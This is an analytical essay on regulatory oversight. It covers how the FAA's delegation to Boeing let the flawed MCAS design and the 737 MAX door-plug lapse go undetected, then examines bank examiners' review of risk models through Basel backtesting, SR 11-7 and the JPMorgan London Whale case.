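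Boeing had designed MCAS for high speeds, but during test flights the aircraft behaved unacceptably when it came close to a stall at low speed. In March 2016 the programme's two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speeds, because the stabiliser has less effect when air flows past the tail more slowly. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. It is unclear whether Boeing coordinated the approval and the request.

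Boeing did not redo its safety analysis when it extended the MCAS software to low speeds. Its engineers had analysed possible failures using Revision C of the software's requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk or failure analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the low-speed values required no new analysis. It also left the low-speed function out of the certification plans and some of the safety documents it had given the FAA. An FAA engineer who read the whole file carefully would have learned about a milder system than the one on the aircraft.

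Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the work. A certification plan sets out how the manufacturer will show that part of a design meets the rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports that the FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40 per cent of these plans to Boeing's unit, and the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process puts the number at 35 of 93. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, using a slightly different count, reports that delegation rose from 28 of 87 tasks (32 per cent) in 2013 to 79 of 91 (87 per cent) by November 2016. The FAA at first kept the system safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated those too.

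The Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process considers it normal for the FAA to delegate more of a large project as it becomes familiar with the design and confident in the designees. The FAA gave up approval of the MAX's flight controls only after several years of review. But familiarity justifies delegation only if the regulator knows the current design, and the FAA's confidence in the flight controls rested at least partly on documents that left out the redesign.

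### Missing information and missing expertise

The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, reported in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The simplest explanation is that the FAA lacked information. How much this explains depends on whether its engineers would have found the fault if Boeing had shown them everything.

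The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document in which the FAA and a manufacturer settle how an unusual design will meet the rules. Preparing that paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column. The panel also believes that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

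The fault itself supports this belief. MCAS did not compare the two sensors or sufficiently limit how far it could move the stabiliser, although FAA guidance already described ways to protect a system against a single failure. In 2015 a Boeing designee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. An FAA engineer with a good knowledge of the field could probably have asked the same question if she had known that MCAS used only one sensor.

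The FAA's response to the first crash is evidence against the panel's view. Nine days after that crash, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots, and in December 2018 Boeing briefed the agency on how it had developed and certified MCAS. The FAA still let the aircraft fly until three days after the second crash. This does not refute the panel, because grounding a fleet is a much harder decision than asking for a second sensor during design, but it shows that the FAA could underestimate the danger even when it knew a good deal more.

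The FAA also shared Boeing's assumption that an MCAS malfunction would look to pilots like a runaway stabiliser, a familiar failure they train for, and this made the fault seem manageable. The ten-second test result might have led the FAA to question this assumption. Without it, correcting the assumption required human factors expertise, in particular knowledge of how pilots behave when several alarms sound at once. The FAA had very few human factors specialists in its certification organisation nationwide, and nobody designed a human factors test for MCAS.

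One of Boeing's calculations shows why documents alone would not have been enough. Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability could be no higher than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the probability that the system would fail by one in a thousand, its figure for the chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions. This allowed the system itself a failure probability as high as one in ten thousand, since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing test flights and that the industry did not normally use it in this way. An inspector who did not know what the figure was for could read the calculation and miss the problem.

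It is harder to say how much the FAA's Boeing office knew. Its 45 staff included 24 engineers, 18 at working level and 6 senior. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some of these were new engineers with little experience of certification. The Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process counted 1,399 members in Boeing's unit, slightly fewer than the earlier estimate of 1,500. Of these, 1,004 worked in engineering, about 42 for each FAA engineer. The FAA's engineers had to audit Boeing's unit and also approve the documents that the agency had not delegated to it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some of the FAA's engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the MAX.

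Finally, the FAA failed to put together what it did know. Information about MCAS went to separate groups, and those who evaluated pilot training did not know how the flight-control design had changed. Even excellent engineers in every group could have missed the danger, because nobody was responsible for combining what the groups knew.

### Designees who did not tell the FAA

Some of Boeing's designees knew about the weaknesses of MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot's attempts to balance the aircraft, a designee raised concerns about faulty sensor readings. Colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted the concerns, and the designee did not tell the FAA. At least four designees knew of the ten-second simulator result, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them reported it to the agency.

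Something similar happened with a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing complained to its supplier that the alert did not work on most of the MAX fleet. A designee agreed to let Boeing postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the fault until after the first crash. By then it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

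Pressure from the company may explain some of this silence. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39 per cent of the designees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions and does not show that pressure changed any decision about MCAS. But the FAA also made a formal finding about undue pressure, based on its interviews with designees. The agency had seen signs of divided loyalty earlier. In a 2015 settlement of several enforcement cases, Boeing paid $12 million and had to agree that the two most senior people in its unit "will not advocate" for the company.

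Boeing's procedures also discouraged designees from talking to the FAA. A designee who had a problem first had to try to resolve it inside the unit. She could contact the FAA directly only on technical points, to understand a method the agency had already documented, and she then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. FAA rules also did not always require her to pass on what she knew. Even an honest designee under no pressure might therefore have raised a concern with her colleagues and accepted their answer without telling the FAA.

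The Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process rejects the common charge that delegation amounts to self-certification. Designees are legally distinct from their employer while they act for the FAA, and companies must shield them from commercial pressure, for example by letting them report problems anonymously. The report concedes that commercial priorities can still conflict with safety. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, however, found that the structure of Boeing's designee unit did not ensure adequate independence.

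The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four instances in which Boeing's designees failed to represent the FAA's interests on the MAX. Its staff were looking for failures and had no reason to count the faults that designees reported and Boeing then fixed, so this evidence doesn't establish how candid designees usually were. But the MCAS case suggests designees may keep quiet about the faults that are most expensive to fix.

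### Experts whom the FAA overruled

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, FAA specialists judged Boeing's approach potentially unsafe and contrary to FAA regulations in disputes over the 737 MAX's rudder cable and the 787 Dreamliner's lightning protection, but senior FAA managers sided with Boeing. The FAA had the expertise to recognize both problems, so in the detection model these were failures to act.

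Neither dispute caused the MAX crashes, and the specialists may have wanted more protection than the rules require. The committee's staff concluded that the managers overruled the specialists out of concern for Boeing's business interests, but that motive is harder to establish than the overruling itself.

A draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety employees in 2020 suggests that the problem went beyond two decisions. Nearly half of respondents disagreed that the agency bases safety decisions on data regardless of outside pressure, and 49 per cent believed it would not address safety concerns. In the certification service, 56 per cent thought outside influence was affecting safety. Employees with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But these beliefs can do harm even if they are unfair, because an engineer who expects her managers to overrule her has less reason to spend weeks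 building a case against a manufacturer.

### How well Boeing understood MCAS

Boeing's staff collectively knew the important facts about MCAS, but some of the people making decisions did not know them all. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of the two managers who approved the redesign in 2016. He later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to it. He said he had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers, although he did not formally supervise any of them.

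Some people at Boeing knew the facts but misjudged them. After the test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation of the MCAS software was a safety issue. A colleague did not think it was, except that a pilot could fight the software and eventually end up in "a large mistrim", with the stabiliser far out of position. Both crashes happened in much this way. Boeing had also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position after each.

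The way Boeing organised its safety work made such mistakes harder to catch. Each team that designed a system also assessed its safety, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review could not establish whether any independent group coordinated the results. Boeing never assessed MCAS as a complete function, and its hazard assessments, which should have helped shape the design, appeared to record what engineers had already settled.

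Shared ignorance therefore explains only part of the failure. An engineer who knew about the single sensor, the repeated activation, the low-speed redesign and the ten-second test would have had good reason to worry. It isn't clear that anyone at Boeing considered all four together. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accuses Boeing of a "culture of concealment", and the withheld test result and the 2013 minutes support that charge. But the minutes show employees trying to avoid extra certification work and training, not hiding something they believed would cause a crash.

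Even if Teal had answered every question fully, he could not have told the FAA facts he did not know. To learn them, an inspector would have needed to speak to the engineers who worked on MCAS, or read their coordination sheets, and then connect facts that Boeing had not connected.

### Whether the FAA delegated too much

The official reviews disagreed about delegation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that excessive delegation to Boeing had eroded the FAA's oversight and public safety. The Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process called delegation appropriate and effective, found that the FAA's level of involvement in the MAX had been appropriate, and warned against dismantling the system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review took a middle position, holding that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety"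 if the FAA is adequately engaged and oversees the work.

The Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process describes its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory". It relied largely on briefings from the FAA, Boeing and others in the industry, and it did not evaluate the aircraft technically. Its account is useful for understanding how delegation should work, but it is weaker evidence about what went wrong with MCAS. The House committee's staff had Boeing's internal emails and could show what people knew and when, but they investigated only Boeing's ODA, so their findings do not establish that delegation fails at other manufacturers.

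The Special Committee defends the system by citing the safety record of US aviation, where deaths fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal year 2019. Manufacturers' employees acted for the FAA throughout that period, but the committee attributes the decline to technology, training and procedures as well as oversight. The figures also exclude the deaths in the two MAX crashes, which happened in fiscal year 2019 but involved foreign airlines.

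The other two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The Joint Authorities Technical Review attached a condition to its statement, and by the review's own account the FAA did not meet that condition for MCAS. Delegation seems safe when the regulator oversees it well, but a given staff can oversee only so much delegated work, and an office with 24 engineers for all of Boeing's airliners had probably taken on too much. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing FAA employees complained that the agency's Boeing office concentrated on meeting the company's certification needs and put few resources into oversight.

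Keeping more of the work might not have been enough, because the same 24 FAA engineers would have had to do it. The agency kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents at first, and for approving the flight controls for several years, but did not discover how dangerous the system could be. Delegating the documents removed another opportunity to find out, but the FAA would have needed current information, more time and probably more human factors expertise to use it.

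All the reviews accept that the FAA should examine new or safety-critical features itself. In May 2019 the agency's acting head acknowledged that MCAS should have been designated safety-critical. The FAA had originally decided whether it was safety-critical based on Boeing's description of it as an extension of a familiar system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not determine how items were chosen for presentation to the FAA's Boeing office, whereas other aviation authorities publish criteria such as novelty and past experience. Without such criteria, even a larger and more expert office would have depended on Boeing to identify which features to examine.

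## What changed in aviation oversight after the crashes

In December 2020, Congress responded to the 737 MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act combined several remedies, and there is now some evidence about which of them work. Much of the early evidence comes from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, drawing on accounts from seven engineers and managers from the FAA, Boeing and the engine maker GE. The seven came forward because of what they thought had gone wrong, so their accounts are detailed but one-sided.

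### Disclosure, designees and delegation

The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, which addresses the information asymmetry between them. It is now harder for a company to argue, as Boeing did about the ten-second simulator test, that the rules did not require it to share a result. But disclosure still depends on the company recognising which facts are critical, and Boeing did not always do this with MCAS.

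Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer, told the committee that Boeing had given the European Union Aviation Safety Agency an incomplete answer about the 737's autothrottle, which controls engine power. The agency knew of five flights on which the autothrottle had disconnected during the approach and the crew had not responded properly, and it asked Boeing whether there were others. Ewbank and a colleague searched Boeing's records in 2014 and found five more events that might have had a related cause. According to Ewbank, managers decided not to mention them because they had not come through the FAA's programme for tracking safety problems in service. The agency had already asked the right question, so more expertise would not have helped it, but an enforceable duty to disclose might have.

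The Act also requires the FAA to approve each designee itself and to assign advisers who supervise designees and talk to them directly. These requirements mainly address independence, since Boeing had been choosing the people who judged its work. They also restore some of the contact that, in Downer's account, the FAA uses to learn whose judgement to trust. In December 2021 the committee was still urging the agency to carry out the requirements. The FAA's Boeing office then had only 31 engineers and technical project managers to supervise all of Boeing's designees.

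To protect designees from interference by their employers, the FAA issued instructions in September 2022 that required companies to report any allegation of it. A 2024 report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*, found that the FAA had closed 14 of the 34 allegations Boeing reported, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been open for more than 454 days on average. Boeing used to take almost six months to report a case, but after it updated its procedures in June 2023, it took no more than seven days. It still left out details that the FAA needed to judge Boeing's own investigations.

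Another provision bars the FAA from delegating certification tasks for safety-critical features until it has verified the assumptions about human behaviour that those features rely on. This would have covered Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. The requirement helps only if the FAA has the expertise to judge such assumptions, because an official who shares the company's mistaken assumption will approve it. When the FAA certified the MAX, its Boeing office had no dedicated human factors specialist and relied on pilots and flight test engineers instead.

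### Experts in the wrong office

The Act ordered the FAA to review whether it had enough technical staff, and the agency missed the September 2021 deadline. Its Boeing office had grown only slightly from 24 engineers in 2019. The whistleblowers thought where the FAA placed its experts mattered at least as much as how many it had. Michael Dostert, an FAA engineer, wrote that the agency's Seattle certification office had many flight-control specialists, some of them senior, when it oversaw Boeing. The separate office that took over in 2009 had two, both with very limited experience and no training on the 737's systems. Joe Jacobsen, who had spent 11 years at Boeing before joining the FAA, estimated that six to eight of the agency's experienced engineers would have spotted the flaw in MCAS if someone had briefed them.

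If Dostert and Jacobsen are right, the FAA caused part of the gap itself and could have narrowed it without hiring anyone. Jacobsen made the estimate knowing how the aircraft had crashed, so he was probably too confident in it. But the FAA seems to have repeated the mistake after the first crash, when it had strong reason to consult its best people. By Jacobsen's account, none of the senior engineers with flight-control experience at Boeing directly supervised the work to fix the design, and the designees who had approved the original design evaluated the fix.

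Managers can also ignore the experts they consult. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the committee that an agency specialist had proposed a steel enclosure, vented to the outside, for the lithium-ion battery of Boeing's 787. Managers overruled the specialist and delegated the battery's certification to Boeing, whose designees approved the design. After batteries caught fire, the FAA grounded the 787 and required a vented steel box. The fires supported the specialist's position, whereas the managers might have been right in the dispute over the 737's rudder cable.

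### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed through about 14,800 feet. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening in the fuselage that some airlines use for an extra exit. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, concluded in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) that the four bolts securing the plug were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

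Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the door plug to repair some rivets beside it, which required removing its bolts. Boeing's procedures called for a removal record, which would have prompted an inspection once the plug was back in place. No one created the record, and someone later closed the plug without its bolts and no inspector checked it. No one experienced in opening or closing door plugs was on duty at either time.

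Boeing's instruction on when to create a removal record ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases where it applied. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times since 2013. Between 2018 and 2023 it came up in 16 compliance cases, of which Boeing disclosed nine and the FAA found seven. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrective actions, but workers kept removing parts without a record.

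The accident also tested whether it helped for the FAA to take back work it had delegated to Boeing. An airworthiness certificate, unlike a type certificate, confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to fly. Since November 2019, only FAA employees had issued these certificates for the 737 MAX, so one of them must have certified this aircraft. That employee's independence from Boeing did not help detect a fault that was missing from the records and probably already hidden behind the cabin wall.

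### Whether more expertise would have caught it

Recognising this fault took very little expertise beyond knowing that the plug needed bolts. A factory photograph shows the closed plug with bolts missing from three visible places. But someone would have had to look at that part of that aircraft before other workers covered it. In the detection model, recognition was high but coverage was close to zero.

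Five FAA inspectors covered 737 production at the time. In the year to September 2023, the FAA did 53 product audits at Renton, each focused on a particular part, assembly or process. Final assembly of a 737 involves more than 2,400 processes, so even if every audit had covered a different one, the FAA would have looked at only about 2 per cent of them. Its inspectors seldom came unannounced or outside the weekday first shift. The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, had "lots of questions about where the FAA was", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*. More inspectors would have helped somewhat, but no realistic number could check every bolt, so the FAA has to audit the company's own system for catching mistakes.

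That kind of audit takes expertise and good records. An inspector who knew the factory well might have realised that if workers often failed to record removals, almost any part could go missing. The FAA's methods made the pattern hard to see. Its audits at Renton that year produced 68 alleged violations, and none mentioned the removal instruction, although FAA inspectors knew of its history. Inspectors could not easily find similar past cases in the agency's software, so they relied on memory, and they tended to treat each case as a one-off. The DOT Office of Inspector General counted 107 violations concerning inspection and testing at the 737 factory over three years. Inspectors classed three as systemic, and the FAA did not have to make Boeing look for a root cause of the others.

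Inspectors also did not always know what to ask for. A senior FAA official told the inspector general that new inspectors often had narrow experience and chose to audit the areas they knew. When FAA inspectors assessed the risks at Boeing's 787 factory, they did not request data Boeing kept that could show which areas, workers and shifts had produced work that needed redoing.

An inspector with only general knowledge of manufacturing could have discovered that inspections of the 787's fuselage were incomplete by asking for a standard document. When a factory begins making a part, it should check an early example against all the design requirements, which the industry calls a first article inspection. One supplier did its first such inspection on the 534th fuselage section it had made. Only one of the fuselage's seven sections ever passed a complete inspection, and it was the only one without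 reported manufacturing errors. FAA managers agreed that reviewing these inspections was good auditing, but the agency did not require it, and the manager overseeing 787 production did not know that any were incomplete.

Oversight failed to prevent the door-plug blowout mainly because inspectors were absent and record-keeping was poor. Knowing more about aircraft design would probably not have helped the FAA, though knowing more about how factories go wrong could have led it to look at the process for removing parts years earlier.

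### Boeing's safety management and the expert panel

The Act also required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding hazards and reducing risks before an accident. The FAA published its rule in April 2024, and manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply. Boeing already had a voluntary system, which the FAA audited only once, in June 2021, and found no violations. After the blowout, the NTSB interviewed 15 people who worked on the 737 line, and none could explain what a safety management system was. The clean audit had shown little about whether the system worked on the factory floor.

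An expert panel that the Act had created to review Boeing reported in February 2024. According to the inspector general, the panel made 15 findings and 31 recommendations on Boeing's safety culture, its safety management system and the FAA's ability to oversee that system. Boeing employees told the panel that the new safety management system should run alongside the existing safety processes without disturbing them. The inspector general's auditors also found that the systems were separate in practice. Boeing handled factory violations through its quality system, which did not pass them to the safety management system, so the people looking for company-wide hazards could miss evidence from production.

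### How Boeing regained its authority

FAA officials first asked to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again in August 2023, five months before the blowout. The official who drafted the request believed Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved. The inspector general analysed that official's own data and found that the average number of problems per 737 inspection had risen by 0.091 a month, or nearly three per aircraft between December 2020 and July 2023. The data did not support the claim of improvement, although the rise may only mean that inspectors had become better at finding problems. The FAA also could not produce any criteria for returning the authority, and the managers who supported the request did not know that colleagues were still investigating complaints of pressure on designees.

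The blowout came before senior officials had approved the request. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing certify some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) argued that this would free its inspectors to watch more of the production process, where someone might have noticed that bolts were missing. In July 2026 it restored Boeing's authority to certify all new aircraft of both types. The FAA (2026) based the decision on eight months of data that showed consistent production quality. The Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) reports that the agency's findings were comparable whether Boeing or FAA staff issued the certificates.

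Alternating weeks between Boeing's designees and FAA staff tested the designees' independence fairly well. The aircraft probably differed little from one week to the next, so if the designees had been more lenient, they should have reported fewer problems. But they knew the FAA was comparing them with its own staff and may have been unusually careful. The test also cannot reveal faults that both groups miss, since their findings would look just as similar if each caught 7 per cent of serious faults as if each caught 90 per cent.

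The critics rely largely on the FAA's earlier record. In *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, Senator Tammy Duckworth, who chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, responded to the inspector general's 2024 audit by condemning any return to the permissive policies that preceded the crashes. Newer problems have added to these doubts. *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reported a penalty for production and safety violations involving the 737. In November 2026 the FAA ordered inspections of 787s because Boeing lacked records of some production checks, which raised the risk that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*). Neither case proves that the July decision was wrong, since the lapses may predate it, but the second again involves missing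 records.

The inspector general opened a new audit the same month, as the FAA was handing authority back, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). airliners.de's *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (2026) reports that the audit will examine the FAA's recently revised method of assessing risk at manufacturers and its checks on how they monitor suppliers.

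Two of the 14 recommendations that the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) made in 2021 remain open, and both concern weaknesses that helped MCAS go unnoticed. The OIG wants the FAA to update the Changed Product Rule, which governs how the agency certifies new versions of existing aircraft, so that it properly covers new technology. It also wants clearer procedures and better records for the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the FAA staff who assess what training pilots will need.

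### Rebuilding expertise inside the FAA

After the blowout, the FAA put more inspectors in the factories and set out to hire more than 15 others. New inspectors take time to learn a factory, and they can leave. In March 2026, the Transportation Department's acting inspector general told Congress that the FAA still struggled to fill inspector posts and keep institutional knowledge (Behm, 2026, *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*). The office that oversees United Airlines had a third of its inspector posts vacant, and the agency sometimes used video for inspections that would normally have to be done in person. These examples concern airline maintenance, but factory oversight draws on similar skills.

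Better records can preserve some of what inspectors learn. FAA rules generally called for destroying records of violations five years after a case closed, so a new inspector could not see from them that a problem had recurred for a decade. The NTSB recommended keeping the records longer and giving inspectors access. Keeping records should cost far less than training an engineer, but they will not include knowledge that inspectors never wrote down. The FAA accepted all 16 recommendations in the inspector general's 2024 audit, but some of its target dates run as late as March 2028, more than seven years after the Act.

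The certification of the 737 MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, suggests that the FAA can still examine a design closely when it chooses to. In August 2026, the agency announced that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors, and had required design changes where necessary (FAA, 2026). This is the agency's own account, and only years of service will test the result. The review took almost a decade, and few regulators could give every product that much attention.

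## Bank examiners and risk models they did not build

Unlike the FAA, bank supervisors do not delegate official findings to the firm's employees. But their examiners have to judge the bank's own models, and a model that shows less risk saves the bank money. Banking also produces far more data than aircraft certification, so researchers have been able to measure the errors in some banks' figures.

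### Why banks set capital with their own models

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have invested plus the profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything, so regulators require a minimum amount. Shareholders often prefer less, because the bank can earn a higher return on each euro of their money by borrowing more.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed its first international capital standard in 1988. The standard gave each type of asset a fixed risk weight and required capital of at least 8% of the weighted total. Nearly all company loans had a weight of 100%, so a €100 million loan needed €8 million of capital whether the borrower was thriving or close to bankruptcy. A bank could therefore earn more interest by lending to riskier companies, without needing more capital.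 To tie capital more closely to risk, the committee let banks use their own models for trading losses in 1996 and, under the 2004 Basel II agreement, for loan losses. Banks need their supervisor's approval to use either kind of model.

For a company loan, the bank's model estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year. A formula written by the committee then calculates what share of such loans would default in the worst year in a thousand. That share is about 14% if the estimated probability is 1%, and about 10% if it is 0.5%. If the bank loses 45% of the money when a borrower defaults and the loan runs for two and a half years, the €100 million loan needs about €7.4 million of capital at a 1% probability of default and about €5.6 million at 0.5%.

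An examiner would struggle to tell which estimate is right, because several years of records might fit either. A hundred such loans would produce, on average, one default a year at the higher probability and one every two years at the lower. The bank, however, gains from the lower figure at once. A bank with €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 10%. If new models cut the risk-weighted assets to €80 billion, the ratio rises to 12.5%, although the bank's loans and capital haven't changed.

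The bank doesn't need to falsify anything to do this. Its modellers have to choose which years of data to use, how to treat missing records and how to group similar borrowers. If five defensible choices give default probabilities between 0.5% and 1%, a bank that always picks the lowest will understate its risk on average, yet it can justify each choice to an examiner.

### Counting the days when a model was wrong

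Supervisors have a check for trading losses that avoids most of these arguments. Banks commonly measure trading risk by value-at-risk, a loss that a bank should exceed only rarely, according to its model. If a bank's 99% value-at-risk for tomorrow is €50 million, the model calculates a 1% chance of losing more than that.

A backtest compares such predictions with what then happened. In the version that the Basel Committee adopted in 1996, the bank takes the last 250 trading days, about a year, and counts the "exceptions", the days on which it lost more than the model's figure. A correct model should have 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average, but luck makes the number vary. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

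C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. Adding the results for zero to four exceptions gives 89.2%, so a correct model shows five or more about 11% of the time. Now take a model with a true coverage of 98%, which means that losses exceed its figure twice as often as it claims. Putting 0.02 and 0.98 into the formula gives an average of five exceptions, but the model still shows four or fewer about 44% of the time.

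The committee divided the possible results into three zones:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Chance for a correct model | Chance for a model with 98% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.03% | 3.0% |

Under the 1996 rules, a bank in the green zone had to hold capital of at least three times its average value-at-risk. The multiplier rose to 3.4 with five exceptions and to 4 with ten, where supervisors presumed the model was faulty. The rising multiplier also gave the bank some reason not to understate its risk, since an overly optimistic model would tend to raise its capital requirement later.

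An examiner needs very little expertise to run this test. She compares 250 pairs of numbers and counts the exceptions, without needing to know how the model works or which of its assumptions are weak. Experts had to choose the thresholds, but only once for all banks. She needs more knowledge in the yellow zone, where the bank may attribute its exceptions to bad luck, a data error or trades made during the day, and she has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

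The test is still more informative than the hypothetical pump audit, which caught 7.2% of serious faults. Suppose one model in ten has a true coverage of 98% and the others are correct. A green-zone result lowers the chance that a model is faulty from 10% to about 5%, compared with 9.3% after a clean pump audit. However, only about 37% of the models with five or more exceptions would be faulty, so an examiner who treated them all as faulty would be wrong about most of them.

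More data would reduce both errors. Over 1,000 days, a correct model should have about 10 exceptions and the faulty one about 20. With a cut-off at 15, the test would wrongly flag about 8% of correct models and miss about 10% of faulty ones. But 1,000 trading days take four years, and the bank will probably change its trades and its model in that time.

Rare losses make this problem much worse. The loan formula estimates a loss that a bank should exceed only once in a thousand years. If the estimate is correct, the bank has a 97% chance of never exceeding it in 30 years. If the bank really exceeds it once in a hundred years, ten times too often, that chance is still 74%. An examiner could therefore learn almost nothing from a clean 30-year record about which of the two estimates she had approved. Counting failures works only for harms frequent enough to count, which would also limit its use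 for AI.

Examiners can instead test the estimated default probabilities that go into the formula, since a large bank has thousands of borrowers. But borrowers tend to default together in recessions, so thousands of loans over five years without a recession provide much less evidence than the same number of independent loans would. A model fitted to those years may pass every test until a recession begins.

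The count also ignores how large a loss is, so a loss one euro above the value-at-risk counts the same as one that ruins the bank. Later Basel standards base trading capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, which reflects the size of those losses. They still use value-at-risk exceptions for the backtest, because counting exceptions is much easier than checking an average of rare losses.

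### What an examiner checked under SR 11-7

When outcomes cannot show whether a model is sound, someone has to judge the model itself. For 15 years, US bank examiners did this under SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter introducing the guidance to banks, sets out the main requirements.

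The bank had to keep an inventory of its models, so an examiner could choose one from it instead of waiting for the bank to suggest one. She could ask for the model's documentation, which had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked, what it assumed and what its limits were. This helped with system knowledge, although the people who wrote the documentation decided which assumptions were worth mentioning.

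The bank then validated the model itself, normally using staff who had not built it, did not use it and had no stake in the result. They had to assess whether the design was sound, including the evidence for the method and the choice of variables. They also had to monitor whether the model still suited the bank's products and customers, for example by comparing its results with those of another model, and to compare its predictions with actual outcomes, as in a backtest. The bank had to review each model at least once a year.

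The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic when the economy is doing well, and described validation as an important check at such times. A bank that lacked the data to test a model properly had to pay more attention to the model's limits and tell senior managers about them. It might then add a safety margin to the results or restrict how the model was used.

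The guidance's central principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get the model changed. This depends on "incentives, competence, and influence", which roughly match independence, expertise and the ability to get action taken in other audits. Under the guidance, the same group of people should have all three.

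An examiner could check much of this without being able to build the model. She could check who the validators reported to, what they had objected to and whether the developers had changed anything as a result. A validation team that had approved forty models in a row without a serious objection deserved a closer look. This resembles Downer's "second-order" regulation, with the bank's validators in place of the FAA's designees.

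The validators were bank employees, and the bank benefited if they approved a model that showed less risk. They might also share the developers' assumptions because they had trained in the same methods. An examiner with little modeling expertise could confirm from the validators' report that they had challenged the model, but could not easily judge how well they had done it.

### The London Whale

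Nine months after the guidance appeared, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, introduced a new risk model in an office that later lost about $6.2 billion. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the case in its 2013 report *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London also held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The portfolio grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. One trader took such large positions that others in the market called him the London Whale.

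In January 2012 the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. The bank temporarily raised the bank-wide limit and gave the office a new model at the end of the month. On 27 January the office's value-at-risk was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one. The change brought the office within its limit without any sales, so its traders could take more risk.

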